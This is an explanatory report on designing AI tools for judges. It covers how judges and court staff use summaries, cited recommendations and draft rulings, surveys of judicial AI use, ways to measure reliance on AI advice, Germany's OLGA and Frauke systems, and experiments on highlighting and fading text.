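# Designing AI tools for judges: saving court time while the judge still decides

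## Judges, court staff and the AI tools put before them

AI tools for judges help judges and court staff read a case file, check it against legal requirements, look up the law, estimate a defendant's risk or write a ruling. Most of the newer ones run on a large language model, a system trained on text that produces an answer word by word and may answer the same question differently each time. Courts adopt them mainly to save time. According to *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026), American state courts receive about 15 million civil cases a year, and roughly three-quarters involve at least one person who cannot afford a lawyer.

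Saving court time is worthwhile only if the judge still makes the decision. That depends a good deal on what the tool displays and when in the case it appears, so this section begins with how a document ordinarily moves through a court.

### One motion, from filing to signature

A motion is a party's request for a ruling. For example, a worker might sue a former employer for age discrimination, and the employer might move for summary judgment. The employer is then asking the judge to end the case before trial because the evidence leaves nothing for a trial to settle. The employer's lawyers file a brief with exhibits, including transcripts of sworn pretrial testimony. The worker's lawyers file an opposition with their own exhibits.

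AI-generated text may already be in the file at this point, because either side may have written its brief with a chatbot. The chatbot is the parties' tool, not the court's, but its mistakes can end up in the court's orders. In *U.S. Courts Navigate Internal AI Adoption as Caseloads Surge*, Saxena (2026) reports an account by San Diego judge Yvonne Campos that a California appeal court in March 2026 reprimanded a trial judge who had signed an order without checking the citations the parties supplied.

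The papers then go to court staff, the law clerks, research attorneys and administrators who prepare the case for the judge. They sort the exhibits, put the events in order, check that the cited cases exist and support the argument, and often write a memo. In some courts they also write a tentative ruling, a draft decision that the judge may change after the hearing. Much of this work is slow. In an interview with Wu for *Judges are increasingly using AI to draft rulings and prepare for hearings*, the Texas federal judge Xavier Rodriguez said that staff take between half an hour and an hour to write a chronology, and that an AI tool gives him one instantly. For a summary-judgment motion in this kind of age case, he described uploading all the evidence and asking the tool to pick out statements that appear discriminatory. The judge may never look at a statement missing from that list, so a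 tool that only sorts evidence can still affect the result.

Next the judge prepares for the hearing. Rodriguez sometimes asks an AI tool for questions to put to the lawyers, or for weak points in the plaintiff's argument. After the judge hears both sides and decides, someone writes the order. Rodriguez uses AI to draft only some orders, in areas of law he knows well and after he has decided the outcome. Once the judge signs the order, it belongs to the court, whether a person or an AI tool drafted it.

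AI output can reach a judge through court staff. In October 2025 two federal judges, Julien Neals in New Jersey and Henry Wingate in Mississippi, blamed faulty rulings on their staff's use of AI (*Judges Admit to Using AI After Made-Up Rulings Called Out*, Bloomberg Law, 2025). The users were a clerk and an intern, according to Wu, and the rulings contained made-up cases and quotations. Lawyers in the two cases caught the errors, which the judges' own review had missed.

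Many cases lack that last safeguard. When a defendant never responds to a lawsuit, the plaintiff can ask for a default judgment, which is a win without a contest. Worledge and colleagues note that defendants respond in only 6% of debt-collection cases in the Superior Court of Los Angeles County, and that the court sends its staff as many as 30,000 default requests in such cases each year. A research attorney checks each request against more than a dozen statutory requirements in an average of four minutes, which the researchers estimated from weekly caseloads and staff hours. The files in their sample averaged about 55 pages. No opposing lawyer will point out a missed defect, so a good part of the scrutiny a case gets happens in those four minutes, and the judge relies on what the research attorney found. Some judges have no clerks and must both check the file and decide the case themselves.

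### Five kinds of output

Although the products on sale are branded very differently, the output they give judges and clerks falls into five kinds.

Reading aids shorten the file or mark it up: summaries, highlighted passages, timelines. They propose no finding. Rodriguez's instant chronology is one.

A cited recommendation proposes a finding and shows the passages of the case file said to support it. The Default Assistant, which Worledge and colleagues designed with judges and research attorneys in Los Angeles, works this way. One of its questions is whether the plaintiff has stated the date of the debtor's last payment. The screen shows the recommendation "Satisfied", a one-sentence explanation with the date, and the sentence from page 2 of the complaint where the date appears. The human reviewer has to choose one of two buttons below.

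Answers to legal questions are about the law rather than the case file. Samantha Jessner, a Los Angeles judge who is testing such a tool in her court's pilot programme, told Wu that she might ask it for the controlling authorities in California on a subject. The risk specific to these answers is fabricated authority, meaning a case, quotation or citation that the language model invented.

A risk score is a statistical estimate of how likely a defendant is to miss court or be arrested again. Judges see these scores only in criminal cases, for instance when deciding whether to release someone before trial, so the age-discrimination suit would not involve one. Finally, draft rulings are text for the judge to edit and sign.

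Some of these outputs bear more directly on the decision than others, and some are easier to check. A clerk can check a cited recommendation in seconds by opening the cited page, although this will not reveal contrary evidence on other pages. Checking a summary completely requires reading the file, which is the work the summary was supposed to save. No page can confirm a risk score, because the event it predicts has not happened yet, and keeping the defendant in jail may prevent it.

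### How many judges use them

The best survey so far of judges' AI use covers federal judges in the United States. For *Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts*, Jaitley, Linna and colleagues (2026) randomly selected 502 of 1,738 active judges, taking about 29% each of bankruptcy, magistrate, district and appeals judges. They emailed the selected judges a five-minute survey in December 2025. Random selection addressed a weakness of earlier surveys, which had taken whoever volunteered. Linna said in Northwestern University's *Federal Judges Report Broad Adoption of AI Tools* (2026) that, to the team's knowledge, no earlier study of federal judges' AI use had used a random sample. Judge Rodriguez, the keen user from the previous pages, is a co-author, but only the Northwestern researchers handled the raw responses.

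The survey covered twelve products, from ChatGPT to the AI research features in Westlaw, a legal database. Of the 112 judges who replied, just over 60% had used at least one in their judicial work. Only 22.4% did so daily or weekly, while 19.6% did so monthly and 19.6% rarely. The remaining 38.4% had never used any of them. Westlaw's AI features were the most widely used, by 38.4% of judges at least occasionally, followed by ChatGPT at 28.6%.

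The headline figure of "over 60%" is less certain than it looks. When asked later what they used AI for, 51% of the judges ticked "I don't use AI in my work", including fifteen who had just reported using one of the listed tools, three of them weekly. Jaitley and colleagues suggest oversight or very light use as the explanation. Either way, the share of judges who think of themselves as AI users is nearer to half.

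The judges used AI mostly for research. Thirty percent used it for legal research and 15.5% to review documents, while 1.8% (two judges) used it to draft documents that they file in cases. The same share said they used it to "make decisions", and 4.5% used it to "inform" them. The judges reported somewhat more use by their staff, with 39.8% saying that others in their chambers used AI for legal research. That figure is probably too low, since a judge may not know whether a clerk is using AI, and a few respondents wrote that they did not know. One judge reported not using AI but having a spouse who does and who passes on the research findings.

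Only 112 of the 502 judges surveyed replied (22.3%), and the response rate ranged from 33.7% among bankruptcy judges to 11.8% among appeals judges, of whom only six replied. The usual sampling error for 112 replies is about nine percentage points either way, but that covers only chance variation in which judges were sampled, not any difference between those who replied and the 390 who did not. If none of the 390 had ever used a tool, the true share of users in the sample would be about 14%, and if all of them had, it would be about 91%. Neither extreme is likely, but Jaitley and colleagues say they cannot tell whether the replies overstate or understate use. Enthusiasts may have been keener to answer, or users may have preferred not to admit it.

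AI use among state judges, who hear most American cases, has been measured less carefully. The best-known source is an annual survey, and its 2025 edition, Thomson Reuters Institute's *Staffing, Operations and Technology* (2025), covered judges and court professionals together. LawNext's *U.S. State Courts Cautiously Approach AI Despite Efficiency Promises and Staffing Crises* (2025) reports that 443 people responded in March and April 2025, that 68% of courts reported staff shortages, and that 17% of respondents said their court was using generative AI. The 17% is consistent with the federal 60% because it measures use by the court as an institution, and an individual judge can try a chatbot without the court having adopted anything.

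The next edition, Thomson Reuters Institute's *Staffing, Operations & Technology* (2026), came out in August and describes state courts as having moved from deciding whether to adopt AI to the harder work of adopting it. Half of the court professionals in that survey reported rising caseloads, more complex cases and persistent backlogs, according to the National Center for State Courts' *Meeting operational demands in a changing environment*. Thomson Reuters sells AI tools to courts, so its report's optimism warrants some caution.

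Smaller studies mostly show how hard it is to get judges to talk about AI. Saxena reports that Campos described a survey of 135 San Diego County judges to which 10 to 12%, or roughly fifteen people, responded; most were unwilling to discuss AI, and several had stopped using the tools after receiving inaccurate information. The National Center for State Courts' *Judicial use of generative AI* is based on 13 hour-long interviews with judges in ten states in late 2025. All 13 used generative AI, but Law360's *Judges Using AI For Some Tasks, But Cautious About Risks* describes them as early adopters, so the interviews help explain how judges use the tools but can't be used to estimate how many do.

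The figures are even scarcer outside the United States. In Britain, 94% of salaried judges took part in the Judicial Attitude Survey, a higher response rate than American surveys get. *The Consistency-Acceptability Divergence of LLMs in Judicial Decision-Making* (2025) describes these judges as open to help from language models but cautious. This finding covers their opinions and doesn't measure their use of the models.

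None of the twelve products in the federal survey is a risk-score instrument. A judge who consults a risk score at every bail hearing but never uses a chatbot could truthfully have answered "never" for all twelve.

### Agreement, reliance and deference

Four terms describe how a judge may treat a tool's output. *Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's output without weighing other available information. *Deference* concerns a single decision, in which the judge adopts an output because the tool gave it, not because the judge reached the same view. The other two terms are rates, which can be calculated only if someone knows the right answer. *Over-reliance* is the share of the tool's wrong advice that the judge accepts, and *under-reliance* is the share of its right advice that the judge rejects.

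An invented example shows why the two rates need to be kept separate. A tool gives a yes-or-no recommendation in 100 cases and is right in 80. Judges B and C both see all 100 recommendations before ruling.

| | Judge B | Judge C |
|---|---|---|
| Right recommendations followed (of 80) | 76 | 66 |
| Wrong recommendations followed (of 20) | 5 | 15 |
| Total agreements with the tool | 81 | 81 |
| Cases decided correctly | 91 | 71 |
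| Over-reliance | 5/20 = 25% | 15/20 = 75% |
| Under-reliance | 4/80 = 5% | 14/80 = 17.5% |

Because the question is yes or no, a judge who rejects a wrong recommendation reaches the right answer. Judge B therefore gets 76 + 15 = 91 cases right, and Judge C gets 66 + 5 = 71. A court administrator who looked only at how often each judge agreed with the tool would see the same number, 81, for both.

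The gap could be wider still. Let *w* be the number of wrong recommendations that a judge follows. With 81 agreements in total, the judge follows 81 − *w* right recommendations and rejects 20 − *w* wrong ones, so the number of correct decisions is 101 − 2*w*. Since *w* can lie anywhere between 1 and 20, an agreement rate of 81% could mean anywhere from 61 to 99 correct decisions. Judge C's result is close to what chance would produce. Someone who followed the tool at random 81% of the time would, on average, accept about 65 right recommendations and 16 wrong ones, and would decide about 69 cases correctly. The agreement rate alone is therefore not enough to tell whether a judge is still exercising independent judgment.

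Researchers who study people working with AI have reached the same view. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments and argue that agreement rates, and likewise ratings of how much people trust a system, do not reveal whether they relied on it when they should have. (The evidence has a limit that matters for courts: 20 of the 22 experiments used lay people or online crowd workers.)

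Even the two better rates don't measure deference. Judge B followed 76 right recommendations, but perhaps B would have ruled the same way in most of those cases without the tool. To find out, an experimenter has to collect the judge's own answer before showing the advice. Suppose B's first answers differed from the tool's in 30 of the 100 cases, and B then switched to the tool's answer in 11 of them, eight times rightly and three times wrongly. Then 70 of the 81 agreements existed before the advice appeared, and B alone would have decided 86 cases correctly instead of 91. For this reason, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, count only the cases of disagreement. They define reliance as the probability that the person goes with the AI's recommendation, given that it differs from the person's own answer. For B that is 11 out of 30, or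 about 37%, compared with a raw agreement rate of 81%. Even a switch doesn't prove deference, since B may have changed an answer because the tool pointed to a page that B had overlooked.

The choice of denominator can make the same behaviour produce a low over-reliance figure in one experiment and a high one in another. The formula in Raees and Papangelis divides the number of correct first answers that a person changed to wrong ones because of the AI by the number of initial disagreements. For Judge B that gives 3/30, or 10%, while the definition in the table gives 25%. Worledge and colleagues instead count the wrong recommendations that a reviewer with the tool accepted in cases that an unaided reviewer got right.

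Guo and colleagues also have a more basic objection to labelling each decision by whether the advice turned out right. Judge C, for example, scored 71, while the tool alone would have scored 80. C would have done better by following it every time, which suggests too little reliance. Yet 15 of C's 29 errors came from accepting wrong advice, which suggests too much. Guo and colleagues therefore separate two losses, one from following the AI too often or too seldom overall, and one from following it in the wrong cases. C's loss seems to be mainly of the second kind, since B agreed with the tool exactly as often and got 20 more cases right. Labelling decisions by outcome can also be unfair to judges. If nothing in the file would reveal that a recommendation is wrong, a judge who accepts it after a careful reading still adds to the over-reliance rate.

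In practice, a working court has no answer key for its cases. To build one for 188 debt cases, Worledge and colleagues had three trained law students review each file separately and took the majority answer on every requirement. Each review took about 14 minutes on average, compared with the four minutes court staff can spend. Recording agreement with the tool, by contrast, takes no extra work, because the software can log every click on "accept".

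## Which tasks go to the tool and which stay with the judge

How much a judge relies on a tool matters only for the tasks the tool is given. Judges rarely discuss in public which tasks those should be, but *Interacting with AI at Work* (Solovey, Flanagan and Chen, 2025) reports discussions with twelve British judges on the subject. Five sat on the UK Supreme Court, one on the Court of Appeal, five in the High Court and one in a county court. They met in three groups of two to six, for an hour each. The first group described judges' daily work, the later groups amended the list of tasks, and the researchers sorted the tasks into ten categories.

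| Task | What the judges said about using AI for it |
|---|---|
| Legal research and preparing for hearings | Would welcome help, but do not trust it yet |
| Courtroom duties | AI could generate instructions for the jury; a person should hear the parties |
| Deliberating and deciding | Keep, with small claims as a possible exception |
| Writing the judgment | Keep the reasoning; background and proofreading could go |
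| Writing for other audiences | Hand over versions for the public or for a child |
| Sentencing | AI could recommend a sentence; views differed on how far to go |
| Administration and management | Hand over routine paperwork |
| Training and development | Keep the work that judicial assistants learn from |
| Public outreach | Podcasts and videos could reach more people |
| Meetings | No specific proposal |

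The judges were most willing to hand over work that comes after the decision, such as explaining a judgment to a child, and work that can easily be undone. One was happy to let AI grant extensions of time because a mistake there is reversible. They wanted to keep the evaluation at the end of a case. A judge is supposed to notice when a logical argument is leading to an unjust result, and they doubted that AI would. Several added that people accept losing more easily when a human has listened to them.

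Legal research was harder to assign to either the tool or the judge. All the judges agreed that a case sometimes has more documents than anyone can read, so they saw a lot to gain from using a tool. But several had asked a chatbot about cases they knew well, and one got invented citations and a summary that reversed what the court had decided. Another had tried Microsoft's Copilot on a set of documents and would not trust it to summarise anything unfamiliar, which rules out most of the documents a judge would want summarised. These trials took place no later than mid-2025, so they are weak evidence about current models.

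Some judges would have delegated much more to AI than others. One was certain that AI could save 10% of their time by reading the paperwork and suggesting the right answer. The 10% is a guess, and suggesting the answer is close to the part of the job the others wanted to keep. Another thought it was harmful for humans to sentence minor offenders, because each judge's preferences affect the result. A third argued that AI reduces confirmation bias because it has no information about what answer the judge expects, but that is true only if the judge's question doesn't reveal the expected answer.

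### Facts at trial and facts on appeal

The judges' answers differed most between courts on the task of setting out the facts. A trial judge hears people who contradict each other and has to decide whom to believe. Suppose a tenant says she reported a leak in March, and the landlord says he first heard of it in June. A tool can list both statements, but if it writes "the tenant reported the leak in March", it has decided the point the trial was about. By the time the case reaches an appeal court, the trial judge has found that she reported it in March, and the appeal is usually about the law. Restating the finding is then mostly copying, which one participant called "extremely tedious".

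The judge who mostly handles county court cases was therefore firm that fact-finding should stay with humans. Another participant complained that three-quarters of an English judgment consists of facts, statutes and the parties' arguments, and wanted AI to write those parts so that the judge could add the decision. Most of the Supreme Court judges, however, write their judgments themselves. One said an assistant might prepare a chronology, but the judge would still go back to the individual documents when writing.

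Solovey and colleagues suggest that AI drafting may make more sense in first-instance courts, where judges have more cases and less time to write. But in those courts, a paragraph of "background" is also most likely to contain a disputed fact. A drafting tool for trial judges would need to separate what both sides accept from what they contest, and it could safely save time only on the accepted part.

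The judges' views also depended on the stakes. One judge could accept a "cheap and cheerful" AI tool for a £500 dispute over a used car, but struggled to see any role for AI in deciding whether to imprison someone or take their children into care. Another pointed out that people file about 1.5 million small money claims a year and that most never reach a judge. Letting AI decide such claims is easier to defend than letting it replace a judge, because often no judge would have decided them anyway.

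### What a dozen judges can and can't tell us

Five of the UK Supreme Court's twelve justices took part, but the one circuit judge is a very small share of the judges who hear ordinary civil cases, and nobody came from the magistrates' courts or tribunals. Judges who agree to spend an hour discussing AI may also be more curious about it than their colleagues. Solovey and colleagues anonymised the quotations, so a reader usually can't tell whether a view belongs to one judge or to six. The groups are therefore good evidence of the reasons judges give, but not of how common each reason is.

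*AI-Curiosity on the Bench*, a later book chapter by the same three researchers, uses the same transcripts from the same twelve people. It therefore isn't independent confirmation, but it adds two remarks that the first paper left out. One judge said that writing the difficult part of a judgment is itself a way of thinking the result through, whereas AI works by prediction. Another worried about recruitment, because people usually take a large pay cut to join the High Court and fewer will do so if the work stops being enjoyable.

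*Surveying Judges about artificial intelligence* (Martinho, 2024) reports similar results from a broader survey of Portuguese judges at every level, from the lower courts to the Supreme Court. The judges wanted training in AI but were less open to changes in legal writing or in their social and institutional role. Solovey and colleagues, who describe the sample as representative, interpret the answers as wariness of robot judges and enthusiasm for AI clerks. The reluctance about writing therefore isn't limited to Britain's top judges, although the evidence for a distinction between trial and appeal comes only from the British groups.

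American federal judges' reported use of AI fits the British judges' views on drafting but not on research. In the December 2025 survey, hardly any American judges drafted with AI, but far more used it for legal research, for which the British judges found it too unreliable. The products may explain part of the difference. The American judges mostly used Westlaw's AI features, and one British judge had said that AI might become useful for research if it drew on authoritative sources and linked to each of them. Heavier use doesn't show that the American judges' trust is justified.

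### OLGA: the judges choose the criteria, the tool sorts the appeals

The Higher Regional Court in Stuttgart has used a tool called OLGA, short for the German for "Higher Regional Court Assistant", for part of its work on diesel-scandal appeals since 2022. In these cases, car buyers sued manufacturers over software that allegedly cut nitrogen oxide emissions only during official tests. In 2023, more than 13,000 of these appeals were pending before four specialised panels of judges. The fullest account of the project is Spoenle (2026), *Artificial intelligence in proceedings relating to the so-called ‘Dieselgate’ scandal*, which was written from inside it.

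The appeals are long and repetitive because the law firms work from templates. The Green group in the state parliament observed that a claim may run to more than 100 pages and differ from the next in only a few points, such as the engine type, but that those points are important (Grüne im Landtag Baden-Württemberg, 2024).

The judges on the panels decide which facts OLGA should look for, such as the engine, the emissions standard and whether the manufacturer recalled the car. They also define the categories of case, based on their own earlier rulings. For each appeal, OLGA then searches the first judgment, the grounds of appeal and the response, extracts the facts and assigns the appeal to a category. If it finds contradictory values, it leaves the classification to the judge.

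The judge can filter the appeals by several criteria at once and see where in the documents OLGA found each fact. A presiding judge can schedule similar appeals by the same lawyers for the same day. German procedure allows a panel to reject an appeal without a hearing if it considers the appeal clearly hopeless. In those cases, OLGA fills the purchase price, date and mileage into a template that the judges wrote. Judges in Stuttgart did the searching and copying themselves before OLGA took it over, whereas in Los Angeles research attorneys do the checking in default cases.

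By 2025, the higher regional courts in Stuttgart and Karlsruhe were both using OLGA. The state's justice ministry answered questions about the tool in the Landtag von Baden-Württemberg's *Einsatz von Künstlicher Intelligenz (KI) in der Justiz Baden-Württemberg* (2025) and said it was not currently pursuing systems that propose decisions. But Spoenle describes an extension that comes close to proposing one. It identifies appeals in which, under the court's formula, the buyer has no loss left to claim, and picks out the matching model decision. The judges wrote the formula, and they still check the result and decide, but they receive the case with the losing side already worked out and a draft attached.

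### How much time OLGA saves

Nobody has published a measured figure for the time OLGA saves. In the Landtag von Baden-Württemberg's *Künstliche Intelligenz in der Justiz* (2023), the same ministry reported the judges' impression that OLGA considerably shortens the work of establishing what a case is about, and that clearing the backlog without it would take many years. IBM (2024) describes sorting the appeals by hand as very time-consuming, but it developed the tool and has a commercial interest in showing that courts need it.

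Spoenle's figures look more impressive, with fewer than 5,000 of more than 28,000 diesel appeals left by autumn 2025, but the 28,000 includes appeals the judges finished before OLGA existed. A fairer starting point is the roughly 13,000 appeals pending in 2023. Even the drop from there has other possible causes, because Germany's Federal Court of Justice clarified the law that summer and the wave of diesel claims later subsided. To isolate OLGA's effect, the court would have needed to compare similar panels working without it over the same period.

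### When similar cases aren't alike

OLGA saves time by letting a judge treat a stack of appeals as variations on one case. This is also risky, because the criteria may leave out a difference that would decide one of the appeals.

The Stuttgart judges faced a version of this problem in 2023. After a ruling by the EU's Court of Justice in March, the Federal Court of Justice held in June that buyers could claim compensation even if the manufacturer had not acted intentionally. It set the amount at 5% to 15% of the purchase price. But a buyer gets nothing if the value of having used the car plus the car's remaining value exceeds the purchase price.

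Two hypothetical buyers each paid €30,000 for cars with the same engine and emissions standard, and neither car was recalled. The first buyer has driven a long way. The court values that use at €16,000, and the car is still worth €15,000. Together these come to €31,000, which is more than the price, so no loss remains. The second buyer's use is valued at €9,000 and the car is still worth €16,000. That total of €25,000 is well below the price, and this buyer may be owed between €1,500 and €4,500. Sorting appeals by engine, emissions standard and recall would put these two in the same group, but after June 2023 they should end differently.

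The panels knew about the change because the country's highest civil court had announced it. They revised the criteria and asked the parties for any newly needed facts that were missing from the files, such as the date of first registration. They tested this in 2024 on at most 100 appeals per panel before extending it to the rest.

An unusual fact in a single file comes with no such announcement. Suppose one buyer's papers include an email from the dealer telling him about the software before he bought the car, which would badly damage his claim that the manufacturer deceived him. If the buyer's knowledge isn't one of the criteria, OLGA won't extract it or find contradictory values, so the appeal will look typical. The opposing lawyer might spot the email, but one who works from templates could miss it too.

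OLGA can also misread a fact that is on the list. Spoenle doesn't say how often this happens, but small error rates compound. If a category depends on four facts, and the tool gets each one right 98% of the time independently of the others, all four will be right in about 92% of appeals. In 500 appeals, roughly 39 would contain at least one mistake. The judge can catch these by clicking through to the source of each fact, but doing so uses up some of the time saved.

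A court could take a random sample of appeals from each stack and read them in full. If 25 of 500 appeals shared some overlooked feature, a sample of 30 would include at least one of them about 80% of the time. If only one appeal were unusual, the same sample would include it just 6% of the time. Sampling is therefore a decent way to check the categories, but it does little to protect a single litigant whose case is different.

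### Frauke: the judge picks the outcome, the tool assembles the text

Frankfurt's local court receives about 15,000 claims a year from airline passengers, mostly variations on a few situations. Frauke, the tool designed for these claims, reverses OLGA's order of work. The Ministerium der Justiz Brandenburg's *Hessen und Brandenburg kooperieren beim KI-Projekt „FraUKe“* (2023), a joint press release by two German states, describes the steps. The judge enters the case number, selects a category such as bad weather, and chooses whether to allow or dismiss the claim. Frauke proposes a statement of facts and reasons only after the judge has made these choices, using standard passages and details such as the flight data. The judge can edit every passage, add others and export the finished judgment.

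Frauke, which commentators often mention alongside OLGA, never went into regular use before the project ended. The Hessian state government told parliament in June 2025 that Frauke was a completed preliminary project, that no AI application was in regular operation in the state's courts, and that the courts had saved nothing through AI (Hessische Landesregierung, *KI in Hessen*, 2025). The government was preparing a successor pilot for the same kind of case. Brandenburg, the other state in the agreement, has spent about €140,000 on its own passenger-claims tool, KAI, according to the Ministerium der Justiz Brandenburg.

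Frauke is still a useful example of a different division of labour. The judge chooses the outcome first, so the tool can't suggest one. But because it supplies suitable reasons for whichever outcome the judge chooses, it can make a hasty choice look well reasoned. It also takes the flight details from the passenger's statement of claim, so a judge who doesn't compare them with the airline's response may adopt the passenger's version of a disputed arrival time.

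The British judge who regarded writing as part of deciding would presumably object to this design. The objection makes sense in a novel case, where trying to write down the reasons can reveal that they don't work. It is much weaker for a claim from the hundredth passenger on the same cancelled flight, when the court has already worked out its reasons and only the name and the amount change.

### The worry about losing skills

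Several of the British judges feared de-skilling, the gradual loss of skills through lack of practice. One said that judges come across things that don't fit while browsing the case papers, and worried that those who rely on AI's account will stop opening the documents. Another worried that quite junior judges who use AI to generate model answers will never practise the skills they need to criticise those answers.

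An experienced judge who stops browsing the file misses information straight away, even with her skills intact, but she can fix this by opening the file again. A junior judge who never learned to read a file critically can't fix the problem that way. She can open the page a tool cites and confirm that the date is there, but she may not realise that a different document ought to exist and is missing.

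The loss could begin before anyone becomes a judge. In the focus groups, the judges agreed that courts have judicial assistants partly to give them a chance to develop. If a tool prepares the chronologies and case analyses, it saves the assistants time, but they lose some of that training. How much they lose surely depends on the task. Copying mileage figures out of hundreds of near-identical appeals teaches very little, but working out a chronology from conflicting documents is good practice for finding facts at trial.

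So far, this loss of skill is only a prediction. Solovey and colleagues recorded judges' fears but did not test anyone's skills. One participant suggested giving half the judges AI assistance to see whether their decisions were appealed less often, but others objected that gathering enough data would take 500 years. The experiment also wouldn't show how well judges who had used the tool decide without it. A quicker test would have judges review a file with a planted defect before they start using a tool and a comparable file a year later, both times without AI assistance. Judges who had not used the tool would also take both tests, to show how much scores change anyway.

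## Reading the file: summaries, highlights and timelines

Summaries, highlights and timelines all save a judge reading time, but they differ in how much of the case file they leave out and which parts. A summary replaces the file with a few new sentences. Highlighting keeps every word and changes only their appearance, for example by shading the important words or fading the rest to grey. A timeline pulls out the dated events and puts them in order.

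### One insurance claim, shortened three ways

Suppose a homeowner sues her insurer for refusing to pay for water damage. Her policy contains this sentence: "The policyholder must report damage within 30 days, except where she could not reasonably have found it sooner." A pipe behind her bedroom wall started leaking on 3 March, and she reported the damage on 16 May, 74 days later. In a letter deep in the file, a plumber mentions that the homeowner found the damp while moving a wardrobe the weekend before she called the insurer.

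An AI summary might read: "The policy requires the policyholder to report damage within 30 days. The leak began on 3 March, and she reported it on 16 May." Both sentences are accurate, but together they make a decent claim look hopeless.

A tool that fades text might print "The policyholder must report damage within 30 days" in black and the rest of the sentence in grey. This is the same mistake about what matters, but the exception is still on the page. A timeline would list the leak, the report and the insurer's refusal, but not the exception, because a rule isn't an event. It would probably also leave out the wardrobe, because the letter gives no date for it.

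| Method | What the reader no longer sees | How an omission could come to light |
|---|---|---|
| Summary | The original wording and whatever the tool left out | The judge goes back to the policy, or a party objects |
| Highlighting or fading | Nothing, but the reader may skip the unmarked or grey words | The judge reads those words where they stand |
| Timeline | Rules, undated events and the context of each statement | A long gap between dates raises a question, or the judge goes back to the file |

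If the homeowner has a lawyer, the lawyer will presumably point to the exception. Many people in American state courts don't have one.

### What makes an interface AI-resilient

*An AI-Resilient Text Rendering Technique for Reading and Skimming Documents* (Gu, Arawjo and colleagues, 2024) calls an interface *AI-resilient* if it helps users notice, judge and recover from the AI's errors. Those errors include choices that would suit one reader but not another. This matters for judges because a detail that is trivial in most disputes may decide the case before them.

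In the homeowner's case, the judge can't notice the omission from the summary, because nothing in its two sentences shows that the policy went on after "30 days". Gu and colleagues compare this to a spam filter, because nobody can tell from the inbox alone which genuine messages the filter removed. With the faded text, the judge can see "except" in grey and notice that the tool has played it down. The whole sentence is in front of her, so she can judge whether that was a mistake. She can recover by reading the grey words, without opening another document or asking the tool again.

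This works only if the judge looks at the grey words. Keeping them on the page lets her notice an omission, but if she has 200 pages to read, she may read only the black text and learn no more than she would have from the summary.

### The highlighting experiment

*Building a Better Lawyer* (Nielsen, Skylaki and colleagues, 2024) compared summaries and highlighting in an experiment with 206 students from nine American law schools. Each student read three complaints, the documents that start a lawsuit: one about race discrimination at work, one about a breach of a company's operating agreement, and one about debt collection. The researchers randomly assigned each student to read the complaints plain, with one-sentence AI summaries, with AI highlighting, or with both.

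The summaries were very short. The one for the debt case said only that the defendant had wrongfully tried to collect an alleged debt by giving the plaintiff false and misleading information. The highlighting was a by-product of the same model, which Thomson Reuters used to help its editors summarise complaints. Nobody had trained the model to mark what a lawyer would need. It calculated how strongly each word had influenced its summary, and the screen shaded the more influential words a darker blue.

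The questions stayed next to the complaint, so students could search the text for each answer. Most questions had a definite answer, such as the state where a debt collector had an address for service. The students also rated whether the plaintiff should win and explained why. The software recorded how long they took and whether they scrolled to the end.

Students with the plain complaints took an average of 1,338 seconds to do all three. Students with highlighting took 941 seconds, about 30% less, or roughly five minutes per complaint instead of seven and a half. Students with only the summary were no faster than those with no help. Students with both took longer than those with highlighting alone, but the evidence for this difference is weak because it is significant only at the 10% level, not the usual 5%. Nielsen and colleagues conclude that too much assistance can cancel part of the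 benefit.

Average accuracy was between 85% and 88% in every group. Ratings of the plaintiffs' chances didn't shift either, and students with highlighting were as likely as the others to reach the end of the document. But with only about fifty students per group, the test for equal accuracy could rule out a gap of about seven percentage points but not a much smaller one, and a court might care about a loss of three or four points.

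The result is weaker evidence against summaries than it seems, because each summary was a single sentence. That left no room for details such as an address for service, so the students had to return to the complaint to answer most questions. A two-page summary written for the question at hand might have saved time, and current language models can write one. It is harder to explain why the highlighting helped. Students who had it did no better than the others on questions whose answers were highlighted, so it didn't help simply by pointing them to the right line.

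Nielsen and colleagues collected their data between January and April 2022, before ChatGPT existed, so they tested an old model. The students worked when they liked and without a time limit, unlike most court staff. Earlier experiments also found that law students and judges behave differently on legal tasks. The researchers suggest that this difference may matter less for looking up facts than for deciding cases, but they didn't test any judges.

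The most important limit for courts is that the students saw only good AI output. Nielsen and colleagues started with 100 complaints and picked from the 58 whose summaries two attorneys had both rated ready to publish. Nobody had to work with a summary that dropped an exception, or with shading that drew attention away from the decisive sentence. The experiment therefore can't show over-reliance, because there was hardly any wrong advice to accept. Nielsen, Swoopes and Glassman, in *Law is vulnerable to AI influence; interface design can help*, nevertheless cite it as showing that some AI-resilient interfaces do not "deform legal judgment". It supports a narrower claim, that good highlighting didn't change how students rated three complaints. (Their essay also applies the idea to legal questions, by displaying several of a model's answers side by side.)

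Later trials have tested newer models, but on broader tasks. LawNext's *Another New Study of Legal AI Shows Some Models Can Significantly Improve* (2025) reports a randomised trial in which AI tools improved the quality and speed of legal work. In the American Arbitration Association's podcast episode *Can AI Make Lawyers Better?*, the law professor Daniel Schwarcz discusses a trial in which law students used AI to synthesise legal materials. Those who used it early in the process did better later, even without it. This is some evidence that AI assistance doesn't always weaken skills, though it comes from one exercise, not years of practice. Neither trial compared highlighting with summaries, so they don't show whether the 30% figure would hold today.

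### Fading text without hiding it

The shading in the students' experiment marked single words, which don't necessarily form a sentence. Gu and colleagues designed a method that fades text in such a way that the black words can be read on their own. It handles one paragraph at a time:

1. The software asks a language model, GPT-4 in their version, to delete words that add little to the paragraph's meaning while keeping it readable. The model may not add or change any words.
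2. It makes the same request eight times, because the answers vary in quality.
3. It compares each answer with the original. If the model has added words anyway, the software removes them, and if the model has replaced words, the software puts the original ones back.
4. It scores each answer from 0 to 1 on four points and averages them: how close the meaning is to the original, how close the length is to 85% of the previous version, how little the model rewrote, and whether the result is grammatical.
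5. The best answer becomes the starting text for another round. The rounds stop when none of the eight answers deletes anything more.
6. The screen then displays the full original paragraph. The words deleted in the first round are the lightest grey, those deleted later are darker, and those that survived every round are black.

If every round meets the target of keeping 85% of the words, about 52% remain in black after four rounds. The reader can read only the black text or add a layer of grey, and should get complete sentences either way. Even the lightest grey has to be legible.

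Gu and colleagues tested this on 18 people recruited through university mailing lists. Each read three passages of about 450 words from the GRE, an American entrance exam for graduate school, and answered four questions on each. One passage was in plain text, one used the new method, and one used an older technique that fades the more common words. With the new method, readers took about 8 minutes, compared with 9¼ for plain text, and scored higher. With the older technique, they scored worse than with plain text. Fading therefore doesn't help by itself, and a tool that fades the wrong words can do harm.

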